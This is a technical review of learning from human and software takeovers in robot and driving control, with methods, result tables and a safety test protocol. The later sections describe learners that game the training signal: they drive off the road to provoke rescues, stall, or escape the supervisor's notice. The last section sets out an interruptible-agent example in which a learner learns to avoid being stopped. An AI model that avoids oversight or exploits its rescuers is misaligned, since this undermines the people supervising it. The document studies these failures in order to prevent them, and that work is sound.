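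Real driving is closer to the second case, or worse. The learner doesn't choose where it drifts, and a competent one rarely goes near the boundary. The boundary also depends on speed, heading and other cars, so there is no single distance to find. Halving the range works only if the supervisor answers consistently, because one wrong answer sends the rest of the search to the wrong half.

### What makes a policy need more help

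Longer tasks need more training, although evidence on how much more is limited. Yin and colleagues trained for about 8,000 steps on opening a drawer and about 50,000 on a task that also involved placing an object inside and closing the drawer. The longer task allowed 4.7 times as many steps per episode (2,100 instead of 450) and took about 6.3 times as much training. This is much closer to proportional growth than to quadratic growth, which would have required 22 times as much. But the comparison covers only two tasks, which involve different skills, and it measures robot steps rather than human effort.

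The starting policy matters because a reinforcement learner with a task reward needs some early successes. In a *UniIntervene++* test, a learner with no help from people or software finished with a 0% success rate on both transferring a ring and folding a towel. Yin and colleagues' cloned policies already opened the drawer in 55% of trials and completed the longer task in 35%, so the operator had less to teach. Demonstrations and takeovers can partly replace each other, which is another reason to report both.

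As a policy improves, dangerous states become rarer, so the supervisor has to watch longer to collect each correction. Suppose the car needs a takeover once every 1,000 steps. At ten steps per second, that is one takeover every 100 seconds, and collecting 50 takes about 83 minutes. If the car needs one every 10,000 steps, collecting 50 takes almost 14 hours. In both cases, the corrections themselves last two seconds each, or 100 seconds in total.

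The supervisor's habits affect the number of takeovers as well as the learning. A cautious person will take over more often than a relaxed one with the same policy. Yin and colleagues therefore allowed their operator to take over only if the robot was about to leave its workspace, had dropped the object, or had lost its grip on it. The operator could not take over just to tidy up the robot's posture or smooth its movements. This rule was especially important because the operator knew which method was running and could have favoured one without meaning to.

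### Letting the robot ask for help

In robot-gated methods, the supervisor can in principle do something else until the robot signals for help. Two earlier methods base that signal on uncertainty. EnsembleDAgger trains several copies of the policy and signals when their actions disagree. ThriftyDAgger combines the novelty of a state with an estimate of risk, and the user chooses how often it should signal.

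Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that uncertainty is a poor guide to when people would step in. In one of their simulated drives, the car in front suddenly turned right. The supervisor would have taken over, but the copies of the policy agreed, so the uncertainty rule didn't trigger a request for help. Later in training, it triggered one on a curve the learner could already handle.

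Their method, AIM, learns to imitate the supervisor's decision to take over. The supervisor first watches one or two episodes and takes over as usual. The software then trains a function Q that is high where a takeover is likely:

label loss = (Q(supervisor's action) + 1)² + (Q(learner's action) − 1)²

The second term applies only if the two actions differ by more than a set tolerance. The labels resemble those of Proxy Value Propagation, but with the signs reversed. As in that method, a backward update spreads the values to earlier steps, so the robot can ask for help before the mistake happens.

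The robot asks for help when Q exceeds the 95th percentile of its values on the learner's stored steps. The supervisor then drives until the squared difference between their action and the learner's proposed action falls within a tolerance. For example, if the supervisor steers −0.4 and the learner would steer 0.1, the squared difference is 0.25. If the tolerance is 0.04, the takeover continues until the two steering values differ by no more than 0.2.

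Because the threshold is a percentile, about 5% of the stored steps exceed it no matter how good the learner becomes. Requests for help can still become rarer, because the stored steps include awkward states from early training that a better learner no longer visits. Cai and colleagues report that AIM's requests became less frequent as it improved.

The comparison used the MetaDrive driving simulator and allowed each method about 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. Every step counts for human-gated methods, because the expert has to watch throughout, but for robot-gated methods only the steps after the robot calls for help count.

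| Method | Who decides | Expert's actions | All training steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| HG-DAgger | supervisor | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | supervisor | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| EnsembleDAgger | robot | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | robot | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | robot | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

The expert succeeded 84% of the time. ThriftyDAgger did no better than the human-gated methods for the same amount of attention, even though its learner practised for almost five times as long. AIM did much better than all of these methods. It also used almost five times as many corrections as Proxy Value Propagation, so it reduces the time the supervisor spends watching, not steering. This is worthwhile if the supervisor can use the free time, but not if steering is what tires them.

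AIM's advantage was clearer in grid puzzles with doors to open. AIM solved 63% of them after 400 expert actions, while ThriftyDAgger solved 42% after 2,000.

These savings would probably be smaller with human supervisors, whom Cai and colleagues did not test. Their expert was a trained network that could take over instantly and never lost concentration. A person asked to take over has to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel.

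### Letting software make the correction

UniIntervene goes further and tries to correct the robot without calling anyone. It estimates progress V on a scale from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at success, and calculates a risk from the last eight steps:

risk = (1 − V) × weighted sum of (0.005 − change in V at each step)

The software steps in when its risk estimate reaches zero, which means that average progress, weighted toward recent steps, has fallen to 0.005 per step or less. In a successful 100-step episode, V rises by about 0.01 per step, so the software acts when progress drops to about half the normal pace. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people behave similarly.

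The software then searches a memory of earlier episodes for a similar situation that later improved, and a second policy moves the robot towards the improved state. A person can still take over if this fails. On five real tasks, *UniIntervene* reports that people controlled the robot for 14.6% of steps, compared with 34.3% with HIL-SERL. Success rose from 81 to 88 of 100 test episodes, but this difference could be due to chance.

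Success depended on the memory as well as good timing. When the researchers removed the memory, the software detected trouble just as accurately, but success on two of the tasks fell from 95% to 85%. The memory also relies on earlier episodes that someone had to supervise or record, and the 14.6% leaves out that work.

UniIntervene++ chooses among three controllers: the policy in training, a controller that returns the robot to a demonstrated path, and a program that plans the task from the positions of the objects. It learns from the results which one to use. It also runs the policy alone at regular intervals, because it could otherwise keep using the other two controllers after the policy no longer needed them.

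| Method | Steps under human control | Success |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

AutoSERL guides the robot with a single demonstration. With UniIntervene++, the policy had assistance on 56% of steps, nearly all of it from the two automatic controllers, so the figure for that method does not mean that the policy learned almost alone. Without the planning program, success fell to zero on both tasks in that test. For a new task, someone would have to write such a program and give the robot a way to locate the objects, so engineering work would offset part of the saving in supervision.

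The number of steps a person controls doesn't measure how long they spend watching the robot. In the ring-transfer task, training took 82,000 steps, or 131 minutes, and a person controlled 0.3% of them, which is about 250 steps, or 24 seconds. A person remained available to take over, but *UniIntervene++* does not report how much of the 131 minutes they spent watching. If they watched all of it, they spent over 300 times as long watching as correcting.

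### What a missed call costs

Whether a supervisor can stop watching depends on what happens when the robot fails to call for help. In one of the ring-transfer tests, AutoSERL's gripper closed without picking up the ring. The software returned the arm to the demonstrated path, and the robot continued as though it were holding the ring. If nobody notices, this failure wastes one episode, but a similar undetected failure in a car could cause a crash.

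The cost of a missed call determines how readily the robot should ask. It should call whenever

chance of trouble × cost of a missed call > cost of a needless call

If failing to call for help when it is needed is 1,000 times as bad as calling needlessly, the robot should call whenever the chance of trouble exceeds 0.1%. Most of its calls will then be needless. Suppose one step in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software calls on 95% of dangerous steps but also on 5% of safe ones. Over 100,000 steps, or just under three hours of driving, it makes 95 useful calls and 4,995 needless ones, and misses five dangerous steps. The supervisor gets little rest, and on a public road would still have to watch for the dangers the software misses.

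A call can also come too late. In the running episode, the bad steering begins at step 50. If the car calls at step 55 and the supervisor needs three seconds to look up and understand the scene, they take over at step 85. To match the attentive supervisor, who took over at step 61, the car would have to call at step 31, while it was still driving well. A car at speed can't stop and wait for the supervisor, as a robot arm often can.

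## Testing whether the policy has learned where safe states end

When a supervisor no longer has to take over, the policy may be able to recover near the edge of the safe region or stay away from the edge, or some part of the system may be able to predict trouble. Each of these abilities needs its own test, in which nobody corrects the policy.

| Claim | Test | Result to look for in the running episode |
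|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Start the policy close to the boundary | From the position at step 61, the car steers itself back |
| Avoidance | Start it in ordinary states and record how close it gets to the boundary | From step 1, the car never reaches the position at step 61 |
| Prediction | Record a risk estimate, then let the run finish | The estimate rises from step 50, and stays low on drives that end well |

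A policy can pass one test and fail another. The policy in the two-fork example copied every recovery and still needed rescuing on every drive. A policy that stays in its lane on a calm day may be unable to recover when a gust pushes it to the edge. A policy that estimates risk accurately can still crash if nothing acts on the estimate.

### Two kinds of boundary

The supervisor's tolerance determines where the permitted set ends, but there is also a physical boundary beyond which no controller could prevent a crash. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) calculates this boundary for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. It simulates maximum braking from a dense grid of distances and speeds to find where the car only just stops in time. The calculation needs no labels from a supervisor.

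With constant braking, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At 10 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from an obstacle, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time.

Takeovers have a similar point of no return. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that an action that never triggers a takeover itself can still lead to states where one is unavoidable. In the running episode, nobody took over when the car began steering right at step 50. If the takeover became unavoidable at step 57, a predictor that only recognises states like the one at step 61 warns too late.

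### Predicting trouble from disagreement

Like EnsembleDAgger, HG-DAgger trains an ensemble of neural networks. Kelly and colleagues use the networks' disagreement as a measure of risk, which they call doubt:

doubt = √[(variance of steering)² + (variance of speed)²]

The variances are taken across the networks' outputs for a single observation. If they are 0.03 and 0.04, the doubt is 0.05. The networks should disagree most in states with little training data, where the policy is likely to drive badly. Such states may also be more dangerous in themselves, because the expert tends to avoid danger while recording.

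The software logs the doubt when each takeover begins, and the threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of the logged values. With 40 takeovers, that is the mean of the last ten. Later takeovers are more relevant because they come from policies more like the final one. The estimated permitted set contains every state whose doubt is at most τ.

Because τ is a mean, some takeovers in that last quarter will usually have happened at a doubt below it. So the threshold isn't cautious, although it may work well on average. If the doubt values are spread evenly around the mean, it permits about half of the states in which the supervisor took over.

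Kelly and colleagues tested this in simulation by starting the trained policy on both sides of the estimated boundary. Each run started at 4 to 5 metres per second, with a heading within 15° of straight ahead.

| Start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the estimated permitted set | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Outside it | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

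The collision rate was 12 times as high outside the set and the departure rate 20 times as high, so doubt separates easier starts from harder ones. But part of the gap may come from starts that were very easy to classify, because some cars apparently began off the road. Starting positions extended 6 metres to either side of the middle of a road with two 3-metre lanes. Even after starting inside the set, the policy crashed about once every 1.6 kilometres, which is far from safe.

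In a second test, the researchers drew maps of doubt for the policy trained on the real car. They calculated the doubt along curved paths ahead of the car, estimated the values between those paths, and marked each pixel as permitted or not. They then compared the maps with the actual layout, counting everything off the road or inside another vehicle as occupied. Across 40 random layouts, τ was close to the best threshold on every measure they examined. With a slightly higher threshold, the maps marked dangerous areas as safe, and with a slightly lower one, they marked safe areas as dangerous.

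This test checks whether doubt can locate obstacles and road edges, which is easier than locating the boundary of safe states. Kelly and colleagues note that some free space is already too close to an obstacle to avoid a collision, like the position 8 metres away in the braking example. The policy's inputs also included its distances to the lane edges and the nearest obstacles, so it already had most of the information the map was meant to show. A policy that drives from camera images would have a harder task. The researchers suggested using the threshold to hand control to a more cautious controller, but left that for future work.

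### Predicting what an action will lead to

A measure of doubt is a single number for the current state and doesn't show which actions would make the situation worse. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) presents a method that predicts the consequences of actions and uses the predictions to drive.

The researchers trained a small wheeled robot to follow pavements at about walking pace. A person walked nearby with a remote control and took over when the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. The person then put the robot back on the pavement and returned control to the software.

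A neural network receives the current camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands, and predicts the probability that the person will be in control at each step of the plan. Half of each training batch consists of sequences that end in a takeover, because takeovers would otherwise be too rare for the network to learn from.

The recordings don't show what would have happened if the robot had continued after a takeover, so the software extends the sequence with random actions and labels them all as takeover steps. For example, in an eight-step sequence starting at step 57 of the running episode, steps 57 to 60 have the label 0 and steps 61 to 64 have the label 1, whatever the later actions are.

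At each step, the robot considers thousands of plans and picks the one whose predicted takeover probabilities have the lowest sum. Suppose the car compares two four-step plans. For steering right, the network predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a total of 1.6. For steering straight, it predicts 0.05 each time, a total of 0.2. The car carries out the first action of the straight plan and then plans again. This lets it avoid a takeover several steps away without a critic. A second term in the planner can favour turning left or right at a junction, but the test routes had no junctions.

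The training data covered 17.4 kilometres and contained 1,926 takeovers, or one every 9 metres. The researchers then tested three methods on 2.3 kilometres of pavement that was not in the data:

| Method | Average distance between takeovers | Implied takeovers in 2.3 km |
|---|---|---|
| LaND | 87.5 m | 26 |
| Behaviour cloning | 13.4 m | 172 |
| Kendall and colleagues' method | 2.0 m | 1,150 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, and because they come from a new location, they are good evidence that LaND avoids takeovers. However, the comparison may be unfair to the method of Kendall and colleagues, because Kahn and colleagues had to reimplement it without the original code and trained it on existing recordings, whereas the original collected its own data as it learned.

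The researchers also trained LaND on an extra 1.3 kilometres of driving and tested it again on the same stretch. The distance between takeovers rose from 101 to 218 metres, which means about 6 takeovers instead of 13. That difference could be due to chance, and the robot had already practised on this pavement.

LaND's results are mainly evidence that the robot can avoid takeovers. Kahn and colleagues show pictures in which the model assigns a high probability of takeover to paths into obstacles, streets and driveways, but they don't report how often its predictions were correct. A person could still take over during the tests, so the distances travelled between takeovers depend partly on that person's judgement.

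Rare takeovers don't prove that a policy can do its task. In an example from Pronovost and colleagues, a supervisor takes over a simulated lander only when it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF, which trains only on takeovers, learned to avoid them by staying away from the ground. A car could likewise stay on the road by never moving, so a test of avoidance also has to measure progress.

### Training the policy to stay away

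WHIRL, Yin and colleagues' method for robot hands, uses a takeover predictor to train the policy instead of to plan. It keeps a cloned policy fixed and trains a second policy to make small adjustments to the cloned policy's actions. A separate model learns to predict the next state, the reward, the chance that the episode will end, and the chance that the operator will be in control at the next step.

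The policy learns to increase the critic's value and also this quantity:

utility = predicted reward − chance of ending − 0.4 × chance of a takeover − disagreement

The last term is the disagreement between five networks that predict the next state. Suppose that at step 60, steering right has a takeover chance of 0.8 and steering left has one of 0.3. All else being equal, steering left has 0.2 higher utility, so training shifts the policy toward steering left.

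The critic never receives the takeover prediction. Yin and colleagues argue that the prediction reflects the operator's habits and attention as well as real danger. If it were part of the reward, the effects of those habits and any prediction errors would spread to the critic's values for earlier steps. The policy could then become too cautious even in open space. Keeping the prediction out of the critic also makes it easy to measure the prediction's effect by switching it off.

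The drawback of this choice is that the predictor looks only one step ahead, or 0.05 seconds on this robot, and no critic propagates its predictions to earlier steps. At step 50 of the running episode, the car is still 11 steps from the takeover, so the prediction discourages the bad steering only if the state resembles others that came just before a takeover. Otherwise, the critic has to learn from the task reward that the steering is bad.

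The takeover penalty will probably also be close to zero beyond the boundary, where it matters most. WHIRL multiplies the utility by a weight that falls as the networks disagree more, so that the policy doesn't learn from unreliable predictions. With the published settings, the weight is 88% at a disagreement of 0.01 and 12% at 0.05. States beyond the boundary are rare in the data, so the networks will probably disagree there.

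Yin and colleagues tested the trained policies with the takeover pedal disabled, so an operator could only make an emergency stop. They counted dropping the object, leaving the workspace and running out of time as failures.

| Task | Cloned policy | Reinforcement learning, no takeovers | With takeovers, no predictive model | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20/30 | 25/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
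| Pick up a LEGO object | 19/30 | 24/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick and place | 13/30 | 19/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Open a drawer | 11/20 | 14/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Open, place inside, close | 7/20 | 13/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 |

Allowing takeovers made almost no difference to success until the predictive model was added. WHIRL, which includes the model, did better than the version without it on all five tasks. Taken separately, the differences are statistically significant on the first three tasks. After a standard correction for making five comparisons, only the difference on pick and place remains significant, although the consistent direction of the results is still some evidence for WHIRL.

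Because the predictive model does several things, the team also trained a version that kept the model but gave the takeover prediction no weight in the policy's training. On the LEGO and drawer tasks, this version needed help for longer than full WHIRL, but not for as long as the version without any model. However, Yin and colleagues measured this by how much the operator intervened during training, and the operator knew which version was running. The takeover prediction seems to reduce the help needed in training. Its contribution to the success rates in the table is unknown, because they don't report how the policy trained without it performed with the pedal disabled.

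Each result also comes from one training run with one operator, and the objects stayed within the region used in training. A successful trial shows that the hand didn't need rescuing, but not how close it came to dropping the object or what it would have done from a worse starting position.

### What a guarantee requires

SAILR, the method of Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, comes with a bound on how dangerous the trained policy can be without supervision. Software does the supervising. It has a backup policy, such as one that brakes, and an estimate Q of the probability that the machine will become unsafe if it takes a given action and then follows the backup policy. It steps in when

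Q(learner's action) − Q(backup action) > η

For example, if steering right has an estimated risk of 0.08, the backup action has a risk of 0.02 and η is 0.05, the difference of 0.06 exceeds η and triggers a takeover. If both risks were 0.9, the software would not step in, because the backup policy would be no safer.

The backup policy then takes the machine to safety, but for the learner the episode ends with a reward of −1. At every other step, the learner receives the ordinary task reward, which is between 0 and 1. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the learner with these rewards.

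For the trained policy, driving without supervision, Wagener and colleagues prove that:

risk ≤ estimated risk of the backup policy from the start + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

Here risk is the probability of becoming unsafe, with later failures discounted. The number σ limits how far Q can understate the risk from one step to the next, and ε is how far the learner's total reward falls short of the best possible under the takeover rule.

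The derivation of the last term assumes that whenever the learner would trigger a takeover, some other action would not. Choosing that action instead gains at least 1, because it avoids the penalty and later rewards are never negative. A policy within ε of the best can therefore trigger takeovers with a discounted probability of at most ε. Until it triggers one, it behaves exactly as it did under supervision.

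The guarantee therefore requires all of the following:

- The backup policy must be safe from the starting state, although it need not be safe everywhere.
- The risk estimate must not be too optimistic.
- Every state in which the software might step in must offer an action that avoids the takeover. Wagener and colleagues call such a set of takeovers partial.
- The learner must be almost optimal.

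These conditions are hard to meet closely enough for the bound to be useful. With γ = 0.99, σ + η = 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to the risk, and 0.01 adds 100, which makes the bound uninformative. The total reward can be as high as 100, so an ε of 0.02 means coming within 0.02% of that maximum. A larger penalty shrinks the ε term but may worsen the policy's performance if good driving would sometimes trigger a takeover.

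The simulated experiments show what can happen when one of the conditions fails. In one task, a two-legged running robot had to move forward quickly while keeping part of its body within a range of heights. One version of the software used a simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action. With this version, the robot never broke the height limit in training but was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed supervision.

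Wagener and colleagues think the likely reason is that the takeovers were not partial. By the time the simple rule reacted, every available action may have triggered a takeover, so the policy could not learn which one to choose. The reward it collected before the takeover could still outweigh the penalty. A version of the rule that looked several steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe without supervision.

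A perfect safety record during training is therefore no evidence that the policy is safe on its own. The guarantee also doesn't cover human supervisors, because nobody can measure σ or η for a person, and a person who reacts late may leave the learner no way to avoid the takeover.

### Reasons a predictor may miss the boundary

Takeover labels reflect a supervisor's habits. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in when progress stalls, which isn't always dangerous. The operator in WHIRL followed a fixed rule about dropped objects and the edges of the workspace, so the predictor learned that rule. Yin and colleagues say the predictor may need recalibrating for a much more or less cautious operator.

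An alternative is to use outcomes as labels. *ReAP* (2026) trains two risk estimators for robot arms, one for the current state and one for the actions the policy is about to take, using only whether each attempt succeeded. Every step of a successful attempt has a target of 0. In a failed attempt, the target rises steadily from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last. These labels don't depend on the supervisor's habits, but someone has to let the robot fail, and the labels don't show when things went wrong. In a failed 100-step drive, step 50 would have a target of 0.49 whether the car was drifting or driving perfectly.

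Another problem is that a good supervisor keeps the machine out of the states the predictor most needs to learn about. The example episode has no steps with the car off the road. LaND makes an assumption about these states, and WHIRL reduces the predictor's influence in them. Neither method can learn from takeover data alone whether the car could have recovered from half a metre further out.

Disagreement among networks is not always a reliable sign of danger. Kelly and colleagues assume that an ensemble behaves like a Gaussian process, a statistical model that usually becomes less certain away from its data. But neural networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake in situations the recordings don't cover. If none of the recordings contains ice, every network may confidently choose the same speed on an icy bend. Networks can also disagree when both choices are safe,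 as may happen when half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right.

### A test protocol

The following protocol tests each claim separately. Developers can run it entirely in simulation or, as Kelly and colleagues did, with a real car on a simulated road, where the car can hit simulated obstacles without harm.

1. **Fix everything in advance.** Stop training, choose the risk threshold, and write down what counts as a failure. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, warns that results based on interventions are very sensitive to thresholds and calibration. It recommends reporting the details of the detector and the data used to calibrate it.
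2. **Allow no takeovers.** Keep an emergency stop, and count each use as a failure.
3. **Locate the boundary without the predictor.** Calculate it from the physics where possible, as in the braking example. Otherwise, find out by trial where a strong controller can still recover. If the predictor chooses its own test cases, the test will miss the states where it is confidently wrong.
4. **Run ordinary drives.** Record how close the car comes to the boundary, how long it stays there, and whether it completes the drive.
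5. **Start on both sides of the boundary.** Just inside, the policy should recover. Just outside, no policy can, but the predictor should still give a warning.
6. **Change the conditions.** Vary the speed, load, lighting and grip.
7. **Bring in a second supervisor.** Let them supervise the same policy in a separate session, and check whether the predictor anticipates their takeovers as well as the first supervisor's.

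Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the fifth step with a humanoid robot in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*. Their system estimates whether the robot can still stop safely. When they triggered the stop, the robot halted stably in states the system had rated recoverable and fell in states it had rated unrecoverable. The falls matter as much as the successful stops, because they are evidence that the system wasn't rating safe states as unrecoverable.

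Testing a predictor under changed conditions can show whether it has learned more than a fixed distance. In the braking example, the car needs 10 metres to stop on a dry road. If a wet road halves the deceleration, it needs 20. Starting 15 metres from the obstacle is safe on the dry road but not on the wet one, so a good predictor must give different answers for the same position and speed. It can do this only if its inputs indicate whether the road is wet.

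The second supervisor helps to distinguish the first supervisor's habits from the physical danger. Suppose the first supervisor takes over when the car is 60 centimetres from the edge and the second at 30, although the physical boundary is the same for both. If the predictor gives its warning at 60 centimetres whoever is supervising, it has probably learned the first supervisor's tolerance. That may be a good safety margin, but the developers should describe it as one.

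The predictor's results should include missed failures, needless warnings, and how early the warnings came. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, likewise says that requests for help must come early enough to prevent failure but not so often that they waste people's effort.

### How many runs are enough

WHIRL picked up the cube in 30 trials out of 30, but its true failure rate could still be considerable. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

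p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

So the result rules out failure rates above about 9.5% at 95% confidence. Yin and colleagues give a success rate of 89% to 100%. Their upper limit on the failure rate, 11%, is slightly higher because they use a two-sided interval and a different formula. For the LEGO task, with one failure in 30, the one-sided limit is about 15%.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
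|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of runs. The same rule works for distance, so a car that drives one kilometre without a collision could still have a collision rate of up to three per kilometre. Running the ten-second drive from the running episode 3,000 times would take more than eight hours, not counting resets.

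The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and represent the conditions of use. Thirty runs from the same starting position in the same lighting are closer to one run repeated 30 times. The limit also applies separately to each condition, so 30 successes on a dry road don't establish a limit for a wet one.

Ordinary drives could all succeed without testing whether the car can recover near the boundary of the safe states. If the car approaches that boundary on one drive in 100, there is a 74% chance that 30 drives will contain no approach. Starting the car just inside the boundary 30 times would test recovery each time, but it wouldn't show how often the car gets there by itself.

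## Whether the policy learns to avoid danger, rely on rescue or avoid the supervisor

Takeovers can become rarer because the car drives more safely, because it barely moves, or because it gets into trouble in ways the supervisor doesn't notice. A policy can also come to depend on the supervisor's rescues. Takeovers then stay frequent, but the supervised drives still end well.

| What the policy has learned | Takeovers | Progress | Danger without supervision |
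|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | rarer | normal | rare |
| Stalling | rarer | low | rare |
| Escaping notice | rarer | normal | common |
| Relying on rescue | frequent | normal while supervised | common |

A learner can pick up any of these habits by following its training signal. None of them requires an intention to deceive anyone.

### How a rescue can make danger look good

Suppose that in the running episode the reward is 1 at step 100, the discount factor is 0.95, and the learner would have crashed at step 61 without the takeover. If the learner were driving alone, steering right at step 60 would have a value of 0. But the supervisor steered the car back and it reached the end of the stretch, so a method that credits step 60 with all later reward gives steering right a value of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13.

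Now suppose that steering straight at step 60 would have kept the car in its lane, but the learner, which drives more slowly than the supervisor, would have arrived at step 110. Steering straight is then worth 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. The recorded values are therefore higher for steering off the road, because that makes the supervisor take over and drive the car faster.

| How the method values step 60 | Steering right | Steering straight |
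|---|---|---|
| True value for the learner alone | 0 | 0.08 |
| Full observed return | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Episode ends at the takeover | 0 | 0.08 |
| One-step update with an accurate critic | 0 | 0.08 |
| Full return minus a takeover cost of 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Ending the episode at the takeover gives the right answer here, but it treats every takeover as a crash, even if the supervisor was overcautious and the car would have recovered. It can also encourage takeovers when the task reward is negative. If the reward is −1 for each step until the car arrives, driving the remaining 40 steps from step 60 gives a total of −40, while a takeover that ends the episode gives −1. The learner would then maximize its reward by provoking a takeover as early as possible, unless takeovers carry a large penalty.

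A one-step update values step 60 using the critic's estimate for the action the learner would take at step 61. That action is steering right, which would cause a crash, so the accurate estimate is 0. But the supervisor always prevents this crash, so the recordings never include it. If the critic's estimate is 0.10 because the supervisor's actions in similar states ended well, step 60 gets 0.095, and steering right once again gets a higher value than steering straight.

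The choice of which action to store can make this error systematic. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) discusses safety filters, programs that replace a learner's unsafe actions with safe ones, and describes storing either the proposed action or the executed one. If the software stores "steer right" at step 61 with the outcome of the supervisor steering left, the critic learns that steering right leads to success. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a related problem it calls action aliasing, in which a filter replaces many unsafe actions with the same safe one, so they all earn the same reward, however dangerous they were.

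In this example, the takeover penalty must exceed 0.05 to make steering straight the better choice. Above 0.13, a drive that needs the takeover is worth less than standing still, which has a value of 0. This does no harm once the learner has found the slow, careful drive worth 0.08. Early in training, though, it may not have found a way to drive without a takeover, and standing still is then its best option.

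### Evidence that learners come to rely on rescue

Li and colleagues gave HACO a takeover cost because its proxy value describes the human and the learner driving together, so a policy that maximises it may fail when it drives alone. They warn that the learner could "deliberately abuse human intervention", for example by driving off the road whenever it is near the edge to make the human take over.

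As described earlier, the car drove for the edge of the road without this cost and never moved when every takeover had a fixed cost. The table compares both versions with the full method:

| Version of HACO | Success | Average return | Crashes per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83% | 349 | 0.79 |
| No takeover cost | 0% | 85 | 1.07 |
| Constant cost of 1 | 0% | 23 | 0.42 |

Li and colleagues attribute the stalling to late takeovers. Another possible cause, based on the calculation above, is that the car can avoid the cost by not moving. Li's team trained each of the two altered versions only once, with one human supervisor, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

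*HAIM-DRL* (2024) also reports that the policy drives towards the boundary when there is no takeover cost. Its figures are almost identical to HACO's, including the same 39.7% success rate when people took over less often. Two separate human experiments would rarely agree so closely, so the paper adds little as an independent replication.

Stronger evidence comes from HACO's predecessor. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated car with a task reward and a simulated expert that took over whenever the car chose an action the expert would have been very unlikely to choose. They set a limit on how many steps per episode the expert should control. The software raised the penalty for takeovers when the car exceeded the limit and lowered the penalty when the car needed less help.

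The full method succeeded on 85% of test drives. Without the limit, the success rate was 0% over five training runs. Takeovers became extremely frequent in training, and the car drove directly towards the edge of the road. This result is much firmer than the one from the single run with HACO, although the expert was simulated and, unlike a person, could not tire of taking over.

The experiment also shows that one-step updates may not be enough to prevent the problem. The method already used them, stored the expert's executed actions, and trained the critic to prefer those actions to the learner's. A task reward did not prevent the problem either. The version with a takeover limit but no task reward still succeeded on 79% of drives, so the limit mattered far more than the reward in this experiment.

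Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured what happens when a safety filter disappears after training. Three simulated robots had to cross a space with four obstacles. The filter changed their actions just enough to prevent collisions. The researchers then tested the policies without it, in 300 episodes per method:

| Training under the filter | Episodes with a collision |
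|---|---|
| Standard actor-critic reinforcement learning | 98.3% |
| Learning only from executed, safe actions | 8.0% |
| The same, plus the filter's answers in invented near-collision states | 0% |

Learning from executed actions removed most of the collisions in this setting, but the resulting policy collided in every episode when tested with 16 robots. The training data contained no crowded near-collisions because the filter had prevented them. Adding invented states to the data reduced collisions to 7% of episodes. That remedy depends on software that can compute a safe action for any state. A human supervisor would have to label imagined emergencies, and would have the same trouble people have with labelling for DAgger.

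Reliance on rescue matters less if the rescuer is always present. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained without regard to its safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind, if the same filter stays on during deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps its filter on, and its policies learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. Keeping the filter on is reasonable for software that runs all the time, but for human takeovers it would mean keeping a person in the driver's seat permanently.

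### Interruptions that should teach nothing

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) worry that an agent will instead learn to avoid being stopped. In their example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside to protect it. These interruptions lower the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which the person did not intend.

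The aim is a learner that neither prevents nor seeks interruptions. Even after many interruptions, it should learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Another of their examples shows how learning to avoid the supervisor can lead to a worse policy. A learner can earn 1 per step by entering a place where a supervisor may interrupt it, or 0.9 per step by staying away. With a discount factor of 0.5, entering is worth 2 and staying away is worth 1.8 if there are no interruptions. If the supervisor interrupts at least half the time, and the learner earns 0 for each interruption, the value of entering falls to 1.75 or less. A learner that treats interruptions as part of the task will therefore stay away, and once the supervisor leaves, its policy will be worth 0.2 less than the policy of entering.

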